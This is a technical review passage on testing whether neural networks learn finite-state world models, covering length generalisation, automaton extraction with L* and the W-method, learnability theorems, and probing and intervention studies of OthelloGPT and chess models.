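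To test the theory, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 125 regular languages. The models saw strings of up to 50 tokens and had to give the automaton's state after each token. On strings of up to 500 tokens, models trained on languages within C-RASP stayed nearly perfect, while models trained on the other languages typically failed soon after length 50. The pattern was the same with ten times as many training strings, and in a second set of 50 more complex languages, where the training strings had up to 200 tokens.

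For each language, the experimenters chose the network size that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points and reported the best successful run. The successes therefore show only that a network can learn the language, without showing how often it does. The failures are more convincing because even this search didn't find a successful run. They also removed the network's information about token positions and put a separator after every token, so that a model couldn't read the state from the latest token alone. Most transformers do receive position information, so the languages in which they can handle longer strings may be different.

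The theory also gives little practical guidance on how long the training strings should be, since Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for all C-RASP programs of depth two. Making the model larger doesn't reliably compensate for training strings that are too short. The same researchers cite experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones, whereas training on 30-digit numbers was enough for some success with 60-digit ones.

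### Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network computes its new state from the previous state and the next token, as an automaton does. It can simulate any DFA if its update rule can represent the transition table. The constant-depth argument doesn't apply because the number of successive computations grows with the length of the sequence. However, an ordinary recurrent network is slow to train because it has to process the tokens one after another.

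State-space models such as Mamba, and other linear recurrent networks, avoid this cost by using a simpler update:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's memory after $t$ tokens, and the token $x_t$ determines the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. Because the update is linear, many steps can be combined in a tree, which allows parallel training. The form of $A$ determines what the network can track. In Mamba and Mamba-2 the matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor and never moves a number to another position. Products of such matrices reduce to products of ordinary numbers, which TC⁰ circuits can compute, so the conditional limit on tracking five objects applies to these models too.

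Richer matrices remove some of these restrictions. A network can track parity by multiplying one number by −1 whenever it reads a 1, so that the sign shows whether the number of 1s is odd. It can't do this if all the factors must be positive. A network can track objects that change places by using a matrix with blocks that swap several numbers.

*Chess-World-Model* tests whether such differences matter in chess. It compares a transformer with three linear recurrent networks that use richer matrices: SLiCE (whose matrices are block-diagonal), Mamba-3, and a version of Gated DeltaNet that allows negative factors. All four models trained on human games to give the full state after every move. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model got the state exactly right. "Cut" random games have the same lengths as human games.

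| Architecture | Human games, 8M parameters | Cut random games, 8M | Cut random games, 40M | Full random games, 40M | Full random games, 40M, board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4 | 39.1 | 97.4 | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| SLiCE | 96.6 | 74.7 | 96.6 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 81.6 | 99.0 | 81.1 | 92.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1 | 88.4 | 98.7 | 61.2 | 87.4 |

With about 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks perform far better than the others. With about 40 million parameters, every architecture scores over 99.9 per cent on human games, and the transformer overtakes SLiCE on cut random games. A theoretical limit for unbounded sequences can therefore have little effect on games of ordinary length once the model is large enough.

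Full random games average 328 moves, compared with 69 for human games, again counting each player's turn as one move. Gated DeltaNet scores lowest on the random games, mostly because it gets both of the state's counters right only 66 per cent of the time. These counters are the current move number and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. On the board alone, Gated DeltaNet and the other recurrent networks do better than the transformer. Between moves 500 and 520, all four architectures score zero on the full state, although they still get 93 to 97 per cent of the individual labels right. Human games seldom last that long, so the models had almost no examples of such high move numbers. A tester who scored only the full state would mistake this lack of examples for a complete failure to track the board.

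Simplifying the recurrent networks' matrices usually lowered the networks' scores. On cut random games, SLiCE lost between 5 and 22 percentage points when restricted to diagonal matrices, and Mamba-2 scored 3 to 13 points below Mamba-3. The models in these pairs also differ in parameter count, but a SLiCE model with 19 million parameters scored 94.4 per cent, while a diagonal version with 27 million scored 91.3 per cent. Negative factors helped Gated DeltaNet at the three smaller sizes and made almost no difference at the largest. The reported intervals reflect only the choice of test games, so retraining might change the ranking of models with close scores.

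### Writing out the intermediate states

A transformer can also avoid the fixed-depth limit by writing down each state before it computes the next. Each step depends only on the last state written and the next input token, so a single layer is enough. The number of successive computations then grows with the length of the sequence, as in a recurrent network. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained this way, with a bias towards recent tokens, readily learned the step-by-step solution instead of a brittle shortcut.

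Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied what happens when a model learns with written intermediate states and then has to answer without them. They trained transformers to give the final state of an automaton after up to 25 inputs. They trained some models on only the final state and others on every intermediate state. A third group started with all the intermediate states, which the experimenters removed a few at a time until the model had to answer directly.

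This procedure can help distinguish a model that cannot represent a computation from one that could represent it but did not learn it. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to compute the parity of a hidden subset of its inputs from written steps, and can then compute the answer without them. Learning the same task from final answers alone is computationally hard. A transformer that fails when trained only on final answers may therefore still have an architecture capable of the computation.

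As models learned to skip more intermediate states, they became less accurate on sequences from a different distribution, in which the inputs had unusually high or low sums. The researchers suggest that the models had switched to shortcuts like those Liu and colleagues describe. At a fixed number of parameters, wide networks learned to skip the steps more reliably than deep ones, which is also what one would expect if the models were computing in parallel rather than repeating the written steps layer by layer.

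A model that writes out each state can still fail on long sequences, because one wrong state can make all the later ones wrong. Training on written states also changes what the experiment tests, because the model receives the automaton's states as labels instead of having to learn from legal strings alone which histories lead to the same state.

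## Extracting an automaton, and what finite testing can prove

The tests described so far produce scores. An experimenter can also extract an explicit automaton from the trained network and compare it with the true one. A program starts both automata in their initial states and finds every pair of states they can reach by reading the same tokens. If one state in a pair is accepting and the other is rejecting, the tokens that led there form a string on which the automata disagree. If there is no such pair, the automata accept exactly the same strings.

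Vafa and colleagues extracted their street map in this way, but their algorithm started with the intersections already known. In general, the experimenter has to find the states as well.

### Dividing up the activations

A recurrent network carries its memory forward in a list of hidden activations, so the experimenter can look for states there. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ units this gives $q^N$ regions, each a possible state. Their algorithm starts in the region containing the initial activations, feeds in each token and records which region comes next. Each newly reached region becomes a state. A standard procedure then merges states that accept exactly the same continuations.

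They tried this on a randomly generated language with ten states. Three of the four networks they trained learned the training set. One of these, with six hidden units, gave the same ten-state machine for $q = 2$, 3 and 4. One of the ten-unit networks also gave that machine for $q = 2$. The machines from other values of $q$ were all different and usually had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues chose the small machine that appeared most often, and it was the one that had generated the strings.

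The extracted machine was more accurate than the networks, which all made a few errors, usually on less than 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 tokens. This is an advantage if the aim is to recover an unknown language. But if the aim is to find out what the network learned, every string that the machine gets right and the network gets wrong is an error in the extraction. Such errors are likely because the rule for choosing among machines favours small ones, and a small machine is enough to recognise the true language.

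### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that these methods can extract a finite automaton where none exists. Two histories lead to the same state only if they have the same future, but the methods group activations into regions by how close they are, and close activations can have very different futures. One of Kolen's examples is the rule $x \to 2x \bmod 1$, which doubles a number and drops the whole part. Two starting values 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps.

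Kolen also described a three-unit recurrent network with this property. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the full range of states the network visits in the long run. Using smaller regions would only delay the split. An algorithm that follows one sample from each region misses the split and reports a single transition where the network has several.

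His other argument concerns how the experimenter draws the regions. Suppose a dot moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn gives a run of rs and then a run of ls of nearly equal length. The runs from dots of many speeds form a language that no finite automaton accepts, because a machine would have to count the rs to determine how many ls may follow. A context-free grammar, a more powerful rule system, can describe it. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, even a context-free grammar is not enough, although the dots move as before.

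This second argument weakens claims about a network's internals more than claims about its outputs. A network trained to accept or reject strings gives definite answers, so an experimenter can compare any extracted machine with them, whatever regions produced it. Agreement would not show that the regions are states the network uses. The argument from sensitivity weakens both kinds of claim, but only for networks that behave like Kolen's example, whose weights he chose himself. When Giles and colleagues extracted machines from a network that had learned Tomita's language 4, they got four states for every $q$ they tried, as one would expect if the activations form separate clusters.

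### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, tells states apart by which continuations are accepted from them and does not use activations. A learner asks a teacher who knows the language two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it is not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

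The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a sequence, each column is a suffix, and each entry shows whether the sequence followed by the suffix is in the language. If two sequences have different rows, they must lead to different states. The learner keeps one representative sequence for each state found so far and fills in a row for each one-token extension of these representatives.

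Take parity, with the language of all strings that contain an even number of 1s. The only column at first is the empty suffix.

1. The learner starts with $\varepsilon$ as the only representative and asks about $\varepsilon$, 0 and 1. The answers are yes, yes and no.
2. The row for 1 matches no representative, so 1 becomes the second one. The learner asks about its extensions, 10 and 11.
3. Every extension now matches a representative, so the learner can read off a complete DFA.

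| Sequence | In the language? | State |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ (representative) | yes | even |
| 1 (representative) | no | odd |
| 0 | yes | even |
| 10 | no | odd |
| 11 | yes | even |

A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. After five membership queries, the teacher accepts the first DFA the learner proposes.

The corridor takes more rounds. The learner first finds that S and R are legal and L is not, and proposes a two-state machine in which L is always illegal. The legal walk RL is a counterexample. When the learner adds L as a column, the rows for $\varepsilon$ and R differ, so it proposes a three-state machine. This machine treats all positions beyond the first as the same, so RRLL is a counterexample. The process continues until the machine has all six states.

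Because every two representatives differ in some column, the learner never proposes more states than the smallest correct DFA has. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so the learner needs no more equivalence queries than that DFA has states. The number of membership queries also depends on the length of the longest counterexample. Zhou describes a newer approach without that dependence, but its bound grows faster with the number of states. The approach also has no guarantee on computing time.

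### A recurrent network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained network as the teacher. The experimenter answers a membership query by running the network on the string. For a sequence model, a string can count as accepted if every token clears the acceptance threshold. Equivalence queries are hard because nobody can compare a DFA with the network on infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues search for a counterexample.

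1. Put all the network's activations in a single region.
2. Feed the same tokens to the network and the proposed DFA, and record which DFA state goes with each region.
3. If the network and the DFA disagree on a string, return it as a counterexample.
4. If two sequences lead to the same region but to different DFA states, run the network on both sequences followed by a suffix that separates those states. If the DFA is wrong about either string, return that string. Otherwise the network separates the sequences too, so split the region and start again.
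5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the DFA.

This method answers part of Kolen's objection. The regions only guide the search, and every state in the final DFA comes from strings that the network classified, so a bad choice of regions cannot add states. But bad regions can still cause the search to miss a difference between the DFA and the network, and Weiss and colleagues point out that accepting a DFA doesn't prove it is equivalent to the network. In one run, the search accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly.

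Their method recovered the correct DFA from networks trained on each of Tomita's seven languages, in under two seconds each. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav set up a harder comparison by training 180 networks on randomly generated languages. They compared L* with two other methods, one that divides activations into equal intervals and one that uses k-means clustering to group sampled activations around $k$ centres. Each row of the table averages ten networks trained on languages with ten states and three tokens. A GRU is a recurrent design similar to the LSTM. Agreement is measured against the network on strings of 100 tokens, and coverage is the share of those strings for which the unfinished machine had all the transitions it needed.

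| Network | Network's test accuracy | L*: states | L*: agreement | Equal intervals: states | Equal intervals: coverage | k-means: states | k-means: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 0.91 | 67.8 | 0.88 | 77,538 | 0.44 | 6.4 | 0.65 |
| LSTM, 500 units | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 64,720 | 0.00 | 11.6 | 0.89 |
| GRU, 50 units | 0.94 | 76.2 | 0.92 | 100,417 | 0.27 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
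| GRU, 500 units | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 82,378 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 0.99 |

L* returned machines of the right size for the networks that had learned their languages. For the others, it usually reached its 30-second limit with a machine several times too large. Dividing every unit's range in two gives $2^{50}$ regions even for the smallest networks, far too many to explore in the 500 seconds allowed. Clustering did almost as well as L* on the 500-unit GRUs.

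A failed extraction can still show that a network has not learned the rule. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their search found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. After 178 seconds, L* produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the researchers never obtained a usable one.

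They also trained networks on strings with balanced brackets, a language that no DFA accepts because brackets can nest to any depth. With each counterexample, the extracted automaton handled one more level of nesting. In 400 seconds their search reached depth 8, while random sampling reached only 2 or 3. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, despite the GRU's perfect score on about 44,600 training strings.

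### Extraction from transformers

Membership queries need only a model's outputs, so they work on transformers too. The search for counterexamples does not carry over directly, because a recurrent network summarises the past in a vector of fixed length, whereas a transformer uses activations for every earlier token, and their number grows with each step. An experimenter could try random strings instead, which were enough for the recurrent networks trained on Tomita's languages but missed the email errors. Another option would be to search directly for illegal predictions, as was done with the chess models.

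For some transformers, an exact automaton provably exists. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) builds on a proof by Li and Cotterell about transformers that have no position information and round every calculation to a fixed set of values. Any such transformer that accepts or rejects strings is equivalent to a DFA that never returns to a state it has left, though the DFA may be far too large to write out. These transformers therefore cannot follow parity or the corridor at every length, since two 1s return parity to its starting state and RL returns the walker to position 1. The C-RASP program for the corridor is consistent with this limit because it corresponds to a transformer that does not round inside attention.

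### Why a finite set of tests is not enough

Suppose the extracted machine is exactly the six-state corridor, and no test of the network has contradicted it. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine unless there is a limit on its number of states. For any finite set of test strings, some other machine would give the same answers on all of them and a different answer on some other string.

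The corridor whose right-hand wall eventually disappears is such a machine, if the wall lasts at least as long as the longest test string. It needs many more states than the ordinary corridor, because it has to count tokens, so a limit on the number of states can exclude it.

With such a limit, a finite set of tests is enough. If two DFAs with $m$ and $n$ states accept different languages, they differ on some string shorter than $m + n$. To prove this, we sort the states of both machines into two groups, accepting and rejecting, then repeatedly split any group whose members go to different groups on the same token. After $k$ rounds, two states share a group exactly when no suffix of up to $k$ tokens separates them. Each round that changes anything adds at least one group, and there are at most $m + n$ groups, so the splitting stops after at most $m + n - 2$ rounds. If the two initial states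 are still in the same group, the machines are equivalent.

The corridor has 6 states, including reject. If the learned machine has at most 20 states, the tester needs strings of up to $6 + 20 - 2 = 24$ tokens. There are $3^{24}$ strings of exactly 24 tokens, or about $2.8 \times 10^{11}$, and checking the answer after every token covers the shorter strings too. At 1,000 strings a second, testing them all would take about nine years.

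### The W-method

Engineers face the same problem when they test whether a device meets its specification. The W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed in the 1970s, gives the same guarantee with far fewer tests by using what the tester already knows about the true machine. For the corridor, it works as follows.

1. Choose a sequence that leads to each state: $\varepsilon$, R, RR, RRR and RRRR for the five positions, and L for reject.
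2. Extend each of these by every string of up to 15 tokens. This is one more than the 14 extra states that the learned machine may have.
3. After each extended sequence, add LLLL and compare the answers after every token. The number of legal Ls reveals the walker's position.

If every answer is correct, the six chosen sequences must lead to six different states of the learned machine, so at most 14 other states remain. As long as some state is unvisited, at least one token from a visited state leads to a new one. Extensions of up to 14 tokens therefore reach every state, and allowing a fifteenth token tests every transition. The final Ls show which corridor state each transition leads to.

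The procedure needs about 93 million strings, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the exhaustive test. At 1,000 strings a second, it would take about 26 hours.

Each additional state that the tester allows for multiplies the number of tests by about the size of the alphabet, which is three here and would be 60 in Othello. Allowing 30 states instead of 20 would therefore multiply the number of tests by about 59,000 here. A cleverer choice of tests can't remove this growth, because the extra states could cause a mistake only after one particular sequence of tokens, and a tester who leaves out that sequence will miss the mistake.

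The tester also has no good reason to assume a limit as low as 20. A network with 50 hidden units, each stored in 32 bits, can be in up to $2^{1600}$ different states. The W-method could answer the equivalence queries in L*, but the answers would be only as reliable as the assumed limit.

### Learning from legal strings alone

A tester can query a network on any string, but the network learned from a sample of legal strings only. Gold's 1967 theorem concerns a learner that also sees only legal strings. A teacher picks a language from a known list and shows the learner strings from that language one at a time, so that every string in it eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language the teacher picked. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always correct.

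The corridor shows why this can be impossible. Let $K_n$ be the set of legal walks of at most $n$ tokens, and $K$ the set of all legal walks. All of these languages are regular. Suppose a learner can identify every $K_n$. The teacher repeats the strings of $K_1$ until the learner names $K_1$, then repeats those of $K_2$ until the learner names $K_2$, and continues this way through every $K_n$. Every legal walk eventually appears, so the language being shown is $K$, but the learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on $K$. Therefore no learner can identify both $K$ and every $K_n$.

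In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a weaker goal than naming the language is attainable. From some point on, a generator only has to keep producing strings that belong to the language and have not yet appeared. Some method achieves this for any list of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The method favours small languages. At each step, it considers the candidates that contain every string seen so far, and looks for one that is contained in all of those earlier in the list. After enough strings, the true language meets this condition, so any candidate further down the list that also meets it is contained in the true language. The method can then safely choose the last candidate that meets the condition.

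A generator can meet this standard without being complete. In the corridor, it could print longer and longer runs of S and never use the other positions. Balogh and Jelasity test for a stricter kind of soundness, in which a model must also continue correctly after legal sequences it would never produce itself.

### Agreement up to a given length

A transformer's size might supply the limit that Moore's theorem requires. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues asked how long test strings must be to distinguish any two different models of a given size. As the previous section reported, no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP programs of depth two or for the corresponding transformers.

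The reason is that these programs can check multiplication by counting tokens. A program can therefore accept a string only if its token counts solve a given set of whole-number equations. If an algorithm could bound the length of the shortest accepted string, we could try every string up to that length to find out whether the equations have a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this in general.

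For transformers that also round inside attention, a sufficient length does exist, and it grows exponentially with model size. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also showed that strings this long are sometimes necessary. A one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the token $a$. With $p = 16$, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 tokens, so tests on those strings can't distinguish it from a model that rejects everything.

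Henry and colleagues give an explicit length. Let $L_s$ be the number of layers in the learned transformer, $D_s$ its width and $d_s$ the width of each attention head, and let $L_t$, $D_t$ and $d_t$ be the same quantities for a transformer that computes the true rules. Let $|\mathbb{F}|$ be the number of values that a stored number can take, and $r$ a constant that depends on the number format. If the two transformers agree on every string of up to $C$ tokens, they agree on all strings, where $C$ is the smaller of

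$$C_0 = r\left(L_s D_s |\mathbb{F}|^{d_s+1} + L_t D_t |\mathbb{F}|^{d_t+1}\right) + 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_1 = \binom{r L_s + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

The proof builds a DFA that reads a string and tracks whether the two transformers have disagreed yet. This DFA can never return to a state it has left, so the shortest string on which the transformers disagree is no longer than the DFA's longest chain of states. Both formulas are upper bounds on the length of that chain.

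With 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, as in GPT-2, $C_0$ exceeds $10^{300}$. The second formula can give a much smaller value when there are few tokens, but Henry and colleagues prove that any bound on this chain must grow at least in proportion to both the number of layers and $|\mathbb{F}|$.

They also prove a version for random tests. If the two transformers disagree on at most a share $\epsilon$ of random strings of up to $K$ tokens, and $K$ is large enough, they disagree on less than $3\epsilon$ of random strings when the maximum length is increased. With two tokens, $C = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $K = 271$ is enough. Random testing takes far less work than checking all $2^{100}$ strings of 100 tokens, but the transformers may still disagree in rare cases.

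The same reasoning applies to training data. When the training strings are only slightly longer than $C$, the number of strings needed for the guarantee grows like $|\Sigma|^C$. That number falls steeply as the strings get longer.

Uniformly random strings can be poor tests of a rule. In the corridor, only about one in 19,000 random 100-token strings is a legal walk, so two models could agree on almost all random strings and still differ on most legal ones. The theorem can be adapted to other distributions that contain enough long strings. It applies only when a transformer of this restricted kind can compute the true rules, which excludes parity and the corridor. It also doesn't cover the GPT-2 models in the chess and taxi experiments, because those models receive information about token positions.

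## Looking for the state inside the network

An experimenter who has a network's weights can examine its activations to investigate how it arrives at its predictions, which output tests don't reveal. After the network processes a walk through the corridor, the experimenter can check whether the activations encode the walker's position and whether the next prediction depends on that encoding.

### Training a probe

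Li and colleagues looked for the board inside OthelloGPT, which has eight layers and represents each move at each layer by 512 numbers.

1. They ran the trained network on many games and recorded the activations after each move.
2. They replayed the games to find the true board at each point.
3. For each tile, they trained a small classifier to tell from the activations whether the tile was black, white or empty. The network's own weights stayed fixed.
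4. They measured the classifier's error on a fifth of the examples, which they had kept out of its training.

A linear probe multiplies the activations $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe replaces $Wx$ with $W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros.

An untrained network is a fairer baseline for a probe's error rate than always answering "empty". Always answering "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time, but a linear probe on an untrained network is wrong only about 27 per cent of the time, because even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred.

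The probe must also be simple. A powerful classifier could work out the board itself from the moves encoded in the activations, so its success would reveal little about the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* therefore restricts probes to a simple class of functions, such as linear ones, and requires that no function in that class can read the state directly from the input. The corridor fails this check because the position is a linear function of the tokens. In Othello, whether a tile is empty also fails, because a tile is occupied once its token appears. Disc colours are a better target because they depend on which discs each move flipped.

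### Testing whether the network uses the state

Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a map of Toronto that its owner can use only to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets, but the owner can't use it to find their way. The last layer of the chess models described earlier seems to be an example, since probes could read the board from it but the move predictions depended little on that information.

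To find out whether OthelloGPT uses its board, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, $B'$, in which one tile had a new state. They did this in small steps:

$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error measured against $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

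If the network doesn't use the encoded board, its predictions should still fit the original board after the edit. Li and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on $B'$, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Across 1,000 positions from legal play, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards provide stronger evidence because the network can't have memorised which moves follow them. The edits targeted only the probe's reading, so the move predictions probably wouldn't match the new board unless they depended on the same information.

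### From black and white to mine and yours

The probes gave a puzzling result. The table shows the lowest percentage of tiles that Li and colleagues' probes misclassified at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

On the network trained on synthetic games, the nonlinear probe gets about one tile wrong per board, while the linear probe does little better than it does on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

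Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the difficulty came from labelling discs by colour. They trained linear probes to classify each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. These probes were right on 99.6 per cent of tiles at the best layer. Linear probes for black and white reached only 75 per cent on the same network, and always choosing the most common state for each tile at each point in the game gives 62 per cent.

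Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$. A linear probe can read $m$, but it can't multiply $m$ by $t$ to get the disc's colour, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a state, because the network may encode the same state under different labels.

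The new labels also made the edits simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations, without any gradient steps. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they removed a disc in the same way, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. They edited the network trained on synthetic games, which also scored close to perfect on the compression and distinction tests, so the internal evidence is consistent with the output tests.

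The network doesn't always need the whole board, however. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probe read every tile correctly with the first layer where the network's own predictions included exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still changed the final predictions after move 30, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves, and the board still affects its final prediction when a shortcut is available.

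### A board built from local rules

Probes and edits don't show how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, argues that the network combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule in the first two layers applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule gives the wrong result when the disc on B4 or C4 is already "mine", and later layers correct the mistake.

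Lin and colleagues found a similar division of labour in the prediction of legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs across the whole board, each of which makes a particular move legal. They then looked for neurons, the individual units in the network's layers, that were active when a pattern for one particular move was present. For 75 per cent of the patterns, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected the pattern almost perfectly, and the figure was 91 per cent with a looser standard. The total appears to include 76 patterns for the four central tiles, where nobody can play, so the true coverage may be higher.

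If the network detected every pattern without error, it would be following the actual rule for legal moves, written out separately for each tile. "Heuristic" better describes the first part of the computation, which determines who owns each disc by combining rules that are often but not always right. Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out a single concise algorithm alongside these rules.

A concise algorithm may not fit into a network of this kind. A person following a game updates the board after each move and uses the result for the next one. As a commenter on the report explained, OthelloGPT can't do this because it finishes working out one board in its later layers, and the early layers for the next move receive nothing from them. Eight layers are also far too few to update the board up to 60 times in a row, and the general method of combining transitions in a tree would need a width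 that grows with the number of possible boards. The lack of a step-by-step procedure therefore reflects the architecture and doesn't show that the network failed to learn the rules. Its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested the idea of local rules on a larger scale. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in each of 913 neurons out of 2,048. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons made it drop sharply.

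The researchers then switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern. For moves outside the central 16 tiles, the probability of the move that this pattern makes legal fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore help to detect the patterns that the trees describe. But in the other 92.3 per cent of positions the move kept at least 1 per cent of its original probability, so the network must also detect the patterns in other ways. The trees also fail to describe more than half of the layer's neurons well, and four questions can't capture a rule with five conditions.

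### Comparing seven language models

Most of this evidence comes from one small architecture, but Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the same Othello games. Every model trained on the full set of synthetic games gave an illegal move as its top prediction less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When predicting two moves in a row, the models that started from random weights made errors in 2.8 to 5.5 per cent of cases.

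Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They instead looked for a linear map $W$ that turns one model's final-layer activations, $F_1$, into another's, $F_2$:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

In one version, they fitted the map to activations from the same games in both models. In another, they fitted it without matched pairs, using only the overall shape of the two sets of activations. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy for the second version and conclude that this is much stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes provided.

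The results show that very different networks can end up with similar representations, but they are weaker evidence that the networks represent the board, because the final layer is where each model forms its prediction. Two models that have learned to predict the same legal moves would have similar final layers even if neither kept track of who owned each disc. The alignment also involves no edits, so it can't show what information the models use. The board edits of Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues remain the better evidence on that question.

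### What a single component can hide

Much of the work on local rules begins with individual neurons. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that looking at one part of a network at a time can mislead, even on a very simple task. Their networks learned to continue strings of balanced brackets of several types, nested up to a fixed depth. The obvious method is to keep a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that seemed to point to the last open bracket.

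Wen and colleagues studied transformers with two layers, in which the first layer gives only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $s(u,v)$ be the second layer's attention score from the latest bracket $v$, a closing one, to an earlier bracket $u$. The layer adds up a vector $a_u$ for each earlier bracket, weighted by $e^{s(u,v)}$, and then rescales the total to a fixed length. Now insert a matched pair, with opening bracket $o$ and closing bracket $c$, earlier in the string. The legal continuations stay the same. If we insert the pair thousands of times, it will swamp everything else in the total unless its two contributions cancel:

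$$e^{s(o,v)}\,a_o + e^{s(c,v)}\,a_c = 0.$$

The vectors $a_o$ and $a_c$ don't depend on $v$, so the ratio of the two weights can't either. The difference $s(o,v) - s(c,v)$ must therefore be the same for every closing bracket $v$. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a network of this kind must meet it to predict perfectly at every length, and that some networks that meet it do predict perfectly.

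Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including one that gives every bracket the same weight. Matched pairs then cancel, so only the brackets still open contribute to the total. A plot of this pattern would be uniform, even though the network as a whole follows the rules. The counting method for the corridor works the same way, giving equal weight to every R and L.

Trained networks also varied widely, and many reached at least 97 per cent accuracy with attention patterns that looked nothing like a stack. Networks with better-balanced attention, a property of the layer's whole computation, tended to generalise better, and training them towards balance improved their results on longer strings. A further theorem shows that a larger random transformer can be pruned to approximate any given transformer, so a single weight matrix may look random even when the network is precise.

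Wen and colleagues add that their results don't contradict attempts to trace complete circuits through a network. OthelloGPT illustrates why the rest of the circuit matters. Lin and colleagues found neurons in its last layer that detect the patterns for a legal move, and switching them off raised that move's probability by an average of 15 percentage points. Someone who looked only at when these neurons were active would expect switching them off to lower the probability.

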